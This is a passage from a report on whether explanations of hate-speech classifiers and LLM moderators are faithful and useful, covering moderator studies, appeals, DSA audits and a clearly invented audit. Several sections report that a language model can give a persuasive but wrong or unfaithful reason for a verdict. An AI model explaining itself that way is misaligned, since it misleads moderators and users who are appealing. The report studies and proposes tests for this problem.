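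Even Llama-70B's consistency is limited evidence that its stated reasons are true, because a model can repeat the same false reason every time. Contradictions are more informative than agreement, since they show that at least one of the model's answers is unreliable.

### Giving the reasons to a second classifier

Some researchers try to make a language model's reasons faithful by feeding them into another classifier. In *TARGE*, Hashir and colleagues (2025) used the language model Mistral-7B to pick out the parts of a post that suggest hate speech, which serve as the rationale. Their system converts the full post and the rationale into two lists of numbers, joins the lists and passes the result to a classifier. The language model also scores and corrects rationales that it may have made up.

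Hashir and colleagues argue that this design makes the explanations inherently faithful, because the classifier uses the rationale. But the classifier also receives the whole post, so its verdict could depend on a group's name elsewhere in the text instead of on the rationale. A better test would be to replace the rationale with one from an unrelated post. If the verdicts hardly changed, the rationale would be a poor explanation of them.

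FRESH, an older method that Hashir and colleagues discuss, uses one model to extract words from a post and gives the classifier only those words, so nothing else in the post can affect the classifier directly. But the classifier may lose context, such as the sentence in which the poster rejects an insult, and the reason the first model chose those words remains hidden.

### Testing a reason by editing the post

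A written explanation can convey more than highlighted words can, such as that a user quotes an insult to reject it, that "juice" stands for Jews in a particular post, or that the policy protects nationalities but not professions. Each of these claims also implies something about how the model should treat other posts, so a platform can use those posts to test the claim.

An LLM moderator might flag "Venezuelans are useless" and explain that the author attacks a nationality by calling its members useless, which the policy forbids.

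| Claim in the explanation | Test | Verdict to expect if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| "Useless" is the attack | "Venezuelans are friendly" | Non-hateful |
| The rule covers every nationality | "Norwegians are useless" | Hateful |
| The post needs a protected target | "Umbrellas are useless" | Non-hateful |
| The author endorses the insult | "It's wrong to call Venezuelans useless" | Non-hateful |
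| The ban on attacking nationalities decides the case | The original post, under a policy that permits such attacks | Non-hateful |

If the model allows the Norwegian version, its explanation is incomplete at best, because the particular nationality also mattered. The last test is possible only with a model that reads the policy. If the model still flags the post after the platform changes the rule, its verdict probably comes from an idea of hate speech it learned in training rather than from the rule it cites.

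These tests need only the model's verdicts, so they work even when it returns no probability. Some models' answers vary between runs, so a platform should repeat each test several times. Passing all five would show that the model behaves as its explanation implies, at least for these edits, which is probably what a user appealing a verdict cares about most. It would not prove that the written steps caused the verdict.

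The same approach can help with the AAE post about people lying before noon, where the model's explanation attributed the flag to the N-word variant. A tester could replace that word with "people" and change nothing else. If the model still flags the post, it is reacting to something its explanation left out, possibly the dialect. If it clears the post, the word did cause the flag, and the platform needs someone who knows how AAE speakers use the word to judge whether it was a valid reason to flag the post.

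## Do explanations help moderators and the people they moderate?

Researchers have to watch people use an explanation to learn whether it is useful, whereas a platform can test whether it is faithful without showing it to anyone. Most studies have measured how fast people work, how much they trust the system or how often they agree with it. Fewer have measured whether people notice the classifier's mistakes, although catching them is the purpose of having someone check its flags.

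### Professional moderators worked faster

The strongest evidence about working moderators comes from Calabrese and colleagues, who found that structured explanations cut reviewing time by 7.4%. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts in three blocks of 800. One block showed only the posts. Another added the policy rule that each post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. The remaining block used structured explanations, which tagged the words that matched parts of the rule, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison.

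The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. The tags cut that by 1.34 seconds, while the text of the rule made no difference. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started with the tagged block, when they were still getting used to the material.

A 7.4% time saving would let 1,000 moderators do the work of about 1,080. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful German tweets, but that Arabic would need at least ten times as many. The saving is useful, but it wouldn't close a gap that large.

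The researchers also planted errors. In each block, 10% of the posts were harmless but had a false explanation of why they broke the policy, and another 10% were hateful but had the wrong explanation. In one harmless post, a woman asks whether women like her are scum, then answers "Shut up". The correct tags mark "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult. The researchers deleted that tag, so the explanation described an attack on women.

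Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations. This suggests that experienced staff can use explanations without becoming much easier to mislead. These moderators knew the policy well, and the researchers had told them to judge the post, not the explanation. But the paper doesn't estimate how much accuracy on the harmless posts changed, so a small increase in missed errors remains possible. The study also measured accuracy against crowdsourced labels, and a professional who disagreed with a label may have been right.

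Calabrese and colleagues took their explanations from human annotations because the best model available had an F1 score of only 53% at producing them. Model-generated explanations would therefore be worse than theirs, and moderators who found half the tags wrong might well stop reading them.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, and only 8% had consistently used the generic explanations. The moderators said they were most often unsure in their normal work because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Tags don't explain any of these, since they only label words already in the post. For a harmless post in African American English (AAE), a note on how speakers use a particular word would probably help more. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for difficult posts, which might improve accuracy but not speed.

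### More trust, but in what?

In *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Meske and Bunde (2022) developed a screen for moderators that highlights the words behind a classifier's decision. They interviewed 11 moderators about an early version and later ran an experiment with 360 people recruited online, half of whom saw the highlights. The last column below converts the published rank statistics into the chance that a random person who saw the highlights gave a more favourable rating than one who didn't. 50% would mean no difference.

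| What participants reported | Effect size (*r*) | Chance of a more favourable rating with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental effort | 0.57 | 83% |
| More informative | 0.39 | 72% |
| More trustworthy | 0.36 | 71% |
| Better understanding of the process | 0.21 | 62% |

These effects are substantial, but all four come from what participants said about the screen. The experiment didn't measure whether their decisions improved, so it can't show whether the classifier deserved the extra trust. One moderator interviewed earlier wanted to use such a tool only if the underlying algorithm performed adequately. Highlights can make people feel that the algorithm performs adequately when it doesn't.

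Agreement with the classifier is no better a measure of success. Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues asked 40 volunteers, mostly students, to moderate English or German texts that came with a suggested label (*Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, 2023). Some volunteers saw labels from a person, some saw labels from a classifier, and some saw classifier labels that a person had revised. The rest used a dashboard that showed the classifier's label and confidence, SHAP highlights and similar texts.

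On German texts, the dashboard group agreed with its labels most often, 76% of the time, which Geleta and colleagues took as a sign that explanations improve moderators' decisions. On English texts, the group with human-revised labels agreed most often.

But the German classifier was right about only 68% of its test texts. If the texts in the experiment were about as hard, a perfect moderator would have rejected 32 of every 100 labels. The dashboard group rejected 24, so it would have accepted at least eight wrong ones. The groups were also tiny, and the group sizes given in the paper would require 80 volunteers, not 40.

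### Can readers tell a faithful explanation from a convincing one?

A master's thesis at LUT University in Finland tried to answer this question for hate speech. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, showed eight people 100 classified posts in four versions:

- BERT's label with no explanation
- an explanation written by GPT alone
- a GPT explanation based on BERT's label
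- a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores for the words

Participants rated each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. They rated all three kinds of GPT explanation higher than the label alone, by roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their trust hardly depended on whether the classification was correct. When it was wrong, trust stayed at 96% to 98% of its usual level.

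Adding SHAP scores to the prose raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points. The added scores didn't help participants identify which explanations did well on the thesis's measure of faithfulness, and participants' ratings had almost no correlation with that measure.

Aziz's thesis doesn't establish its conclusion that people can't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, though the conclusion may be true. The thesis measures faithfulness by how well an explanation matches the words that HateXplain's annotators marked, which is a measure of plausibility. The result about trust doesn't depend on this measure and is more useful, but eight people are very few, however many ratings each gives.

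### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. An explanation can encourage it by giving people a reason to accept a verdict they would otherwise have questioned. The people who followed wrong legal advice in Sekwenz and colleagues' reporting experiment were over-relying on it.

An explanation can increase reviewers' over-reliance on a classifier and still raise their overall accuracy if most of the flags in the test are correct. In this invented example, explanations make reviewers more likely to confirm correct flags but less likely to catch wrong ones.

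| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags confirmed | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong flags caught | 80% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy if 90% of flags are correct | 89% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy if 30% of flags are correct | 83% | 75% |

A researcher who tested these explanations on mostly hateful posts would recommend them. But when hate speech is rare, most flags can easily be wrong, and a platform where that happens would restore fewer harmless posts after adopting the explanations. Reviewers would probably also be faster and more confident, since agreeing with a flag takes less thought than disagreeing.

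An evaluation should therefore report the share of the classifier's wrong flags that reviewers catch with and without the explanation. It should also report the share of correct flags they overturn, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would catch every wrong one. Both figures cover only flagged posts. To learn whether explanations help reviewers find hate speech that the classifier missed, a platform would also have to give them posts that the classifier had cleared.

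A comparison group without explanations is essential, though Wang and colleagues' test of whether annotators could spot racial bias lacked one.

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 online participants to review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful. Only six were hateful. Some participants saw only the tweets, while others also saw LIME highlights or a counterfactual edit.

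Accuracy was about 48% with highlights and 47% with edits, and the paper reports no significant improvement over no explanation. Accepting all 12 flags would have given 50%. The tweets were the ones the classifier was least sure about, so they were probably hard for people too. Nguyen and colleagues report that highlights led to significantly better accuracy than edits, but the printed averages imply an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, not the stated 0.34, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

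The study gives better evidence about how the work affects the people who do it. Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, for a combined score between 6 and 30. The score rose by 3.4 points without explanations but by only 1.7 with highlights, perhaps because people could look at the marked words without taking in the whole insult. Among those who saw edits, it rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants, whom the hateful tweets targeted, and by 1.7 for others. The study made many comparisons, and several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, so the findings need to be replicated with professional moderators.

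If such differences are real, a platform might want to assign hate speech against a group to moderators outside that group, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest considering. That could spare moderators in the group distress, but it could also exclude the reviewers best able to recognise a reclaimed slur or a harmless sentence in AAE.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the classifier

Before any posts arrive, platforms can also have people decide which kinds of flags to trust. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with 240 crowdworkers, who each wrote at least ten rules. A rule names a word, and the system acts on a comment only if it contains that word and the model predicts that it is toxic.

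The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Some participants wrote rules for similar comments and others for comments from Reddit, where the model did much worse. Even at a very strict threshold, about two in five of the Reddit comments it flagged were false positives. The researchers had once tried a version of it in a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because of false positives.

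The rules made the model more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. Many Reddit moderators already work by reporting every comment that contains a chosen word. The rules did better than this method on Wikipedia comments but not on Reddit comments.

Some participants saw each comment with the words the model had used highlighted. Others also saw a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour as a whole, in the form of a list of the 15 words it used most often. Participants with the list wrote rules faster than those who saw only the predictions, but neither kind of explanation produced better rules. On Reddit, participants with the list wrote less precise sets of rules than those who saw only the predictions.

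Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common but imprecise words, and give one frequent swear word as an example. That word can't explain the whole difference, since 58.6% of participants chose it whether they had the list or only the predictions. Other words on the list, such as "idiot", may have contributed more.

Unfaithful highlights probably did not cause these disappointing results. One part of the model selected words from the comment and another made the prediction from those words alone, so the highlights showed all of the second part's input. Even a faithful explanation of a poor model can lead people to copy the model's mistakes.

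### What people do after a removal

Much of the research on users comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate communities and can choose whether to explain a removal. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand why it had happened and 29% expressed frustration. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

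The survey can't show that the explanations caused these attitudes, because communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules or friendlier moderators. The researchers didn't judge whether each removal was right, so a higher fairness rating could mean that someone had understood a correct decision or accepted a wrong one.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a companion study of behaviour, linked removal explanations in a sample of 32 million posts to users' later posts and removals. It found that explanations often taught people the community's norms. A later paper, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023), treats the benefits for sanctioned users as demonstrated. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Who, Why, and How*. They grant that explanations can encourage people to keep posting,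 but think it is unclear whether those people have accepted the rules or learned to get around them.

Zhou and colleagues examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They classed an unusually steep fall in a user's posting as self-censorship, an unusually high rate of further moderation as resistance, and the absence of both as compliance. Notices from bots were associated with more compliance and less self-censorship than notices from people, while notices from a shared moderation team account were associated with the most self-censorship.

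Bots may handle more of the routine breaches, such as formatting errors, which are easy to correct, so this doesn't prove that users prefer to hear from a bot. Longer explanations went with less resistance after routine breaches but could backfire after serious ones, for which appeals to the good of the community worked better. The researchers tested 480 such interactions between wording and offence, and only 33 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so a platform shouldn't base its notices on any one of them without an experiment.

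These outcomes are especially hard to interpret when a classifier over-flags a user. If a filter keeps removing someone's ordinary posts in AAE, that person will look resistant for writing as before, or compliant for switching to mainstream English, which the rules never required. Hartmann and colleagues warn that wrongly moderating AAE can reduce participation by its speakers, and that systematic errors can damage trust among creators from marginalised groups. A study of explanations for these users would need people who know the dialect to decide which removals were mistaken.

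### What someone needs in order to appeal

One post discussed earlier used a form of the N-word common in AAE to complain that people were lying before noon. If a platform removes the post as hate speech, its author can guess which word caused the removal but not how the platform understood that word.

A useful notice would therefore explain how the platform interpreted the post as well as which rule it applied. For example, it could say that the platform read the post as calling Black people dishonest. The author could then reply that the word just means "people" here and that the complaint isn't about race. This matters most when no one disputes the facts, as with quotations, jokes and reclaimed slurs. The notice should also say whether the author can submit context, such as the message they were answering.

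Even a minor removal can be worth contesting if it was a mistake, because it may count toward a ban. In Reddit's debating community ChangeMyView, a removed comment counts as a public formal warning that its author can appeal, and moderators typically ban people only after three warnings, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019).

Designing these notices for perceived fairness is risky. According to Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier research, sending people to generic guidelines makes moderation seem less fair, while clear explanations improve trust. But the GPT-3 experiment showed that a language model can write a clear and persuasive explanation for the wrong verdict, and if the post's author believes it, they may not appeal.

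The success rate of appeals wouldn't reveal whether mistaken explanations discourage people from appealing. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts. With a stock notice, users appeal 40 of the removals and win 20. With a persuasive but mistaken reason, they appeal ten and win five. Half of the appeals succeed in both cases, but the platform restores 15 fewer posts in the second. The share of wrongly removed posts that the platform restores is the better measure, and it requires an independent check of removals that nobody appealed.

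The person who decides the appeal can over-rely on an explanation too. If they see the model's case for removal before the author's reply, they may look for reasons to confirm it. Showing both together seems safer, because people in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong advice much better when they saw arguments on both sides.

### One post, three readers

Moderators, users and auditors make different decisions about the post on lying before noon. A moderator has perhaps half a minute to decide whether it breaks the rule, and needs to know how AAE speakers use the slur and what counts against removal. The user who wrote the post needs to know the rule and how the platform interprets it. An auditor wants to know whether the system would also flag the post if "people" replaced the slur, and how often it flags harmless posts in the same dialect.

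An explanation that suits one of these readers can mislead another. One tweet in Nguyen and colleagues' study insulted Chinese people and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". The counterfactual edit removed only the hashtag, and the classifier then passed the tweet with the insult intact. This explanation is excellent for an auditor because it exposes a serious fault in the classifier, but a moderator could take it to mean that the insult is acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, because participants who saw such edits afterwards agreed slightly more with biased statements about Asian people than those who saw no explanation.

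## What evidence would be enough for each use?

An explanation that helps an auditor find a fault can mislead a moderator, so nobody can certify a classifier's explanations as sound for every purpose. A platform can only defend a narrower claim, such as "moderators catch more wrong flags when they see these highlights". To make that claim testable, the platform has to say in advance which result would count against it.

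### Five uses in order of risk

A misleading explanation is riskier when fewer people check the classifier's decisions. A developer who follows one loses a few hours of work, but when software removes posts automatically, the first person to notice a mistake may be the person who wrote the post.

| Use | What the explanation must be | Test | Result that should stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Faithful | Plant a shortcut like the suspected one | The method usually misses it |
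| Ordering a review queue | Faithful, if explanations affect the order | Compare with a queue ordered by score alone | Reviewers find no more hate per hour, or one group's harmless posts crowd the top |
| Advising a reviewer | A valid ground wherever it supports a flag | Randomised trial with and without explanations | Reviewers catch fewer wrong flags |
| Telling a user why a post was removed | A valid ground, and the one the platform acted on | Experts check the cited rule, and testers edit the post as the reason implies | The rule doesn't fit the post, or the verdict survives edits that should reverse it |
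| Removing posts with no human involved | Faithful and a valid ground | All of the user-notice tests, plus false positive rates for each group | The data can't rule out an unacceptable rate or gap for some group |

Most review queues need no explanations, because the classifier's score sets the order of review. Explanations matter only if the platform uses them for sorting, for example to send posts to a specialist when their flags seem to depend on the word "gay".

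An explanation can help a reviewer even if it isn't faithful to how the classifier made its decision. The tags that made Snapchat's moderators faster came from human annotators and didn't describe any classifier. The moderator makes the decision in that case, so the moderator's own reason has to be valid. When nobody reviews a flag, the platform's only reason for removing the post is whatever triggered the classifier, so that trigger must itself be a valid reason for removal.

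Moderators and users also have to be able to follow the reasons they read, so plausibility helps, but it isn't enough for any of the five uses.

This scheme is a synthesis that no law or standard contains as a whole, and the results that should stop a use have no official backing. Some parts do have support. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed judging faithfulness by purpose, Bastings and colleagues designed the planted-shortcut test, and Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a ground for each restriction. On automatic removal, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw itself discouraged customers from fully automating decisions with Perspective.

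*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) is the closest thing to an official testing standard. It sets rules for the yearly audits that Article 37 of the DSA requires of the largest platforms. Its preamble says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, such as independently reproducing accuracy figures or probing the system with adversarial inputs. Auditors must justify their sample sizes and, where appropriate, consider minorities. The regulation sets no test of whether a classifier's explanations are faithful.

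### An invented audit

Suppose an encoder classifier flags every post that scores above 0.80. Moderators check each flag on a screen that highlights the two words with the highest attributions. The platform now wants to remove flagged posts automatically and send each author a notice quoting those two words.

It hires an auditor, who sets a limit before seeing any data. Automatic removal is acceptable only if the results rule out a gap of two percentage points or more between the groups' false positive rates.

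| Test | Sample | Invented result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and mainstream English | 1,140 of each | 4.2% of AAE posts flagged, 2.0% of the others | No automatic removal |
| Counterfactual pairs | 400 sentences, each with "Muslims" and with "Christians" | 20 flagged only with "Muslims", 2 only with "Christians" | No automatic removal |
| Deleting the two highlighted words, or two random ones | 500 flagged posts | Score falls by 0.46, or by 0.12 | Highlights pass on average |
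| The same deletion test by dialect | 450 mainstream posts, 50 in AAE | Score falls by 0.49 and 0.21 | Highlights are doubtful for AAE |
| Planted shortcuts | 100 posts for each shortcut | Method finds a planted word in 96, a missing "is" in 15 | Developers can look for trigger words, not grammar |
| Trial with moderators | 40 people, 100 flags each | 81% of wrong flags caught without highlights, 74% with them | No highlights for moderators |

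The number of harmless posts comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *n* is the number of posts per group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For rates of 2% and 4%, *n* is about 1,140. With 200 posts per group, the auditor would miss that gap about four times in five. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 posts per group.

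These samples are small enough to be practical. If three people each label all 2,280 posts at 100 an hour, the work takes about 68 hours in total. The auditor draws the posts at random from everything that users of each dialect wrote, because a sample of flagged posts couldn't give a false positive rate. The auditor identifies users' dialects from what they say about themselves, rather than guessing from vocabulary.

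The classifier flags 48 of the harmless AAE posts and 23 of the others. The gap is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.6, so the classifier does not meet the limit. If it had flagged 23 posts in each group, the interval would have run from −1.2 to 1.2 and the classifier would have met the limit.

Speakers of AAE have to label the AAE posts, because the result can depend entirely on who labels them. Suppose annotators who didn't know the dialect had wrongly called 25 of the 48 flagged posts hateful. Those 25 flags would have counted as correct, leaving 23 errors among 1,115 posts labeled not hateful, a false positive rate of 2.1%. The gap would have disappeared from the audit even though the classifier hadn't changed.

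For the counterfactual pairs, the auditor uses harmless sentences that make equal sense for either religion. Only the 22 sentences whose verdict changed with the religion's name are evidence of the swap's effect. If the name made no difference, the sentences flagged for only one religion should split about evenly between the two, and a split as uneven as 20 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 8,000 audits.

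The deletion test needs random words as a comparison because deleting almost any word can lower a score. The auditor deletes the same number of words each time and picks the random ones from nouns, verbs and adjectives, since deleting the highlighted words could too easily lower the score more than deleting "the" and "of".

Testing with planted shortcuts requires the platform's help, because someone has to train new copies of the classifier. In one copy, a nonsense word determines the label. In another, the label depends on a missing "is", and the auditor counts a success if the method highlights the words on either side of the gap. The poor result on that copy is consistent with the weak deletion result for AAE, where a classifier may be reacting to many small features that two highlighted words can't represent.

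In the trial, each moderator sees highlights on half of the flags, chosen at random. About 70% of the flags are wrong, as on the platform itself. With highlights, moderators work faster and confirm 93% of the correct flags instead of 88%, but their overall accuracy falls from 83% to 80%.

The platform can reject the proposed notice without a trial, since two quoted words don't tell an author which rule the post broke. It should therefore keep its moderators, take the highlights off their screens and let developers use the highlights only to look for trigger words. It can add harmless posts in African American English and harmless mentions of Muslims to the training data, then try again with new test posts.

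### How an average hides a failing group

The highlights in the invented audit passed the deletion test on average because only 50 of the 500 flagged posts were in AAE. An auditor who looked only at the overall average of 0.46 would have approved them for everyone. But 50 posts is a small sample, so the auditor should collect more flagged AAE posts before acting on the AAE result of 0.21.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular group. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated sentences, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service had a false positive rate of 39% overall and as high as 99% for one group.

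When results are broken down by group, small samples can be falsely reassuring. If a classifier flags none of 100 harmless posts about Roma people, its true false positive rate for such posts could still be about 3%. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the groups fare equally, so automatic removal should depend on what the data rule out. On the other hand, testing 20 groups at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm even if the classifier treats them all alike, so the auditor should repeat a surprising result on fresh posts.

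### What the published audits checked

Article 37 lets the auditor demand access to data, staff and testing environments, which would be enough to run nearly all of the hypothetical audit. But the auditor is required to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

The first auditors used little of this power. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. EY's other audits contained similar statements, as did KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may be imprecise or biased, which Holznagel fairly calls a reason to investigate them.

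EY also reached no conclusion on some of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them. These duties included giving statements of reasons and handling complaints, which are the parts of the Act that matter most to someone whose post has been removed.

In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting found gaps in how X had assessed the effect of its content moderation on risks to society, and gave the only negative conclusions on the platforms' main risk duties. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X then hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. A platform that chooses and pays its auditor can evidently replace a strict one.

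KPMG (2026) reports that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. This is weak evidence that moderation improved, because opinions can also improve when platforms document their procedures better, and KPMG is one of the auditors.

Neither Holznagel nor Albert describes an audit that measured a moderation classifier's false positives by dialect or by the group a post mentions. The latest round of risk reports seems to focus on other issues. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, traced age checks, generative AI, scams and the guidelines on protecting minors through the filings of 12 services. Some reports from that round have not yet been published.

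Platforms' own transparency reports come a little closer. According to Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, platforms should break down the reports' accuracy figures by language. That could reveal that a classifier works badly in Hungarian, but it would combine AAE and mainstream English in one figure. The public database of statements of reasons is less helpful because, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out, the DSA doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderated.

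The Digital Services Act's use of the word "accuracy" is a further weakness. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that literal accuracy doesn't suit rare content. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate. They also object that the Act doesn't specify which labels to measure accuracy against.

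The audit by Hartmann and colleagues is therefore a better model for testing group errors than the official reports described here. But it covered commercial services that anyone could query, and outsiders can't send test sentences to a platform's internal classifier in the same way. Academic studies often skip such tests too. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

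### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 of the DSA could fill some of the gaps that auditors leave. Since 29 October 2025, qualified researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Article 40(12) separately covers publicly accessible data, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to consider first whether that data would be enough. It usually wouldn't be enough for research on wrongful removals, because a removed post is no longer public.

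Researchers who had the removed posts, their scores and the rules cited could ask speakers of a dialect to judge which removals were wrong. To calculate false positive rates, they would also need a random sample of posts that stayed up. It is doubtful whether a right to data also lets them run new counterfactual pairs through the classifier.

The EU's system for giving researchers access to platform data is new. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot programme, reports that significant barriers to access remain in practice. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting to support the first requests, so published studies of moderation errors may take some time.

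### What reversals on appeal can show

Appeals provide evidence all year round. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. The figure also covers every kind of rule, from nudity to fraud.

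Figures for hate speech exist on a much smaller scale. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it examined 77 removals for hate speech and disagreed with 35 (45%). It also examined 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and disagreed with the platforms in 70% of cases. Both kinds of error are evidently common among disputed posts, but with only 77 removals examined, the share of wrong removals among all such disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%, even if the 77 were a random sample.

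The Appeals Centre's decisions aren't a random sample, because platforms often fail to send it the disputed content. It then decides for the user by default, which happened in 72% of its decisions of all kinds. Users won 88% of the time with defaults included, and 59% of the time when the Centre saw the content.

Another appeals body, User Rights, has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the platform's decision was unjustified in 84.4% of User Rights' concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Eder, Russo and colleagues work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software. They still report that Meta's platforms ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in only about 13% of cases, compared with nearly 90% for TikTok. A successful appeal may therefore not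 restore the post.

Platforms could correct for this selection by checking some removals that nobody appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 1,000 and the platform rightly reverses 300. Experts then check a random sample of the other 9,000 and find that 8% were wrong, which suggests about 720 more errors. The overall error rate is about 10%, far below the 30% reversal rate on appeal, but fewer than a third of the errors were found through appeals.

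Reversals are more useful as a warning sign. If the success rate of appeals against hate speech removals doubles in the week after an update, something has probably gone wrong. But this comparison requires a stable appeals process. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitments to make complaints easier to access on Facebook and Instagram. If more people with weaker cases then appeal, the reversal rate could fall even though the classifier hasn't changed.

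### When to test again

A yearly audit can describe a classifier that the platform has already replaced. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and auditors must check whether platforms identified such features correctly. Albert reports that in at least three first-round audits, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to make this assessment but did not say that any particular launch had required one.

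Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. Three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested disclosed no date for their model. The researchers ran their main experiments in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. However, a platform that knows when it changes something can choose its tests more efficiently.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Everything, including the planted shortcuts |
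| New threshold | Error rates for each group and the trial with moderators |
| New policy text for an LLM moderator | Labels for the test posts, error rates and checks of the stated reasons |
| New explanation method | Deletion tests, planted shortcuts and the trial with moderators |
| No change for several months | Error rates on recent posts |

A new model needs a new test with planted shortcuts, because an explanation method that works on one model can fail on another. A new threshold changes which posts the classifier flags, and so the mix of posts that moderators see, even though the scores and their attributions stay the same. Testing needs recent posts even when nothing has been updated, because slang and coded insults change.

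The auditor should also keep some test posts secret. If developers train the classifier on the same 1,140 AAE posts, it may learn those posts and pass the next audit while still flagging similar ones.

### Are error rates enough?

In the invented audit, both results that blocked automatic removal came from counting verdicts, and neither required an explanation. A critic could conclude that explanations are unnecessary. A platform that measures errors for each group, swaps group names and observes its moderators already knows a good deal about what happens to people's posts. Adding highlights or written reasons may mainly provide false comfort, since they can raise trust in a classifier that doesn't deserve it. Wang and colleagues found that attributions were no substitute for measuring unfairness directly when choosing between models. A regulator given sensible explanations might even stop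 asking for the error rates.

This is a convincing argument about approving a classifier. But users can't learn from error rates what to contest when their posts are removed, and developers can't learn what to repair. The gap of 2.2 points for AAE could come mostly from one reclaimed slur or from a dozen features of grammar. If the highlights point to the slur, a developer can replace it in the 48 wrongly flagged posts and run the classifier again. If 30 of them now pass, the developer knows which harmless examples to collect first. Outcome tests also cover only the groups and features the auditor thought to include, and an explanation may occasionally point to another one.

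The two positions are compatible if an explanation can be evidence against a classifier but never evidence for it. If the explanation highlights "Muslims" and replacing that word reverses the classifier's decision, the platform has found a fault. If it highlights only insults, the explanation method may have missed the cause of the decision, or the fault may appear in posts that nobody checked. The platform therefore still needs to test the classifier on its 1,140 harmless posts from each group.
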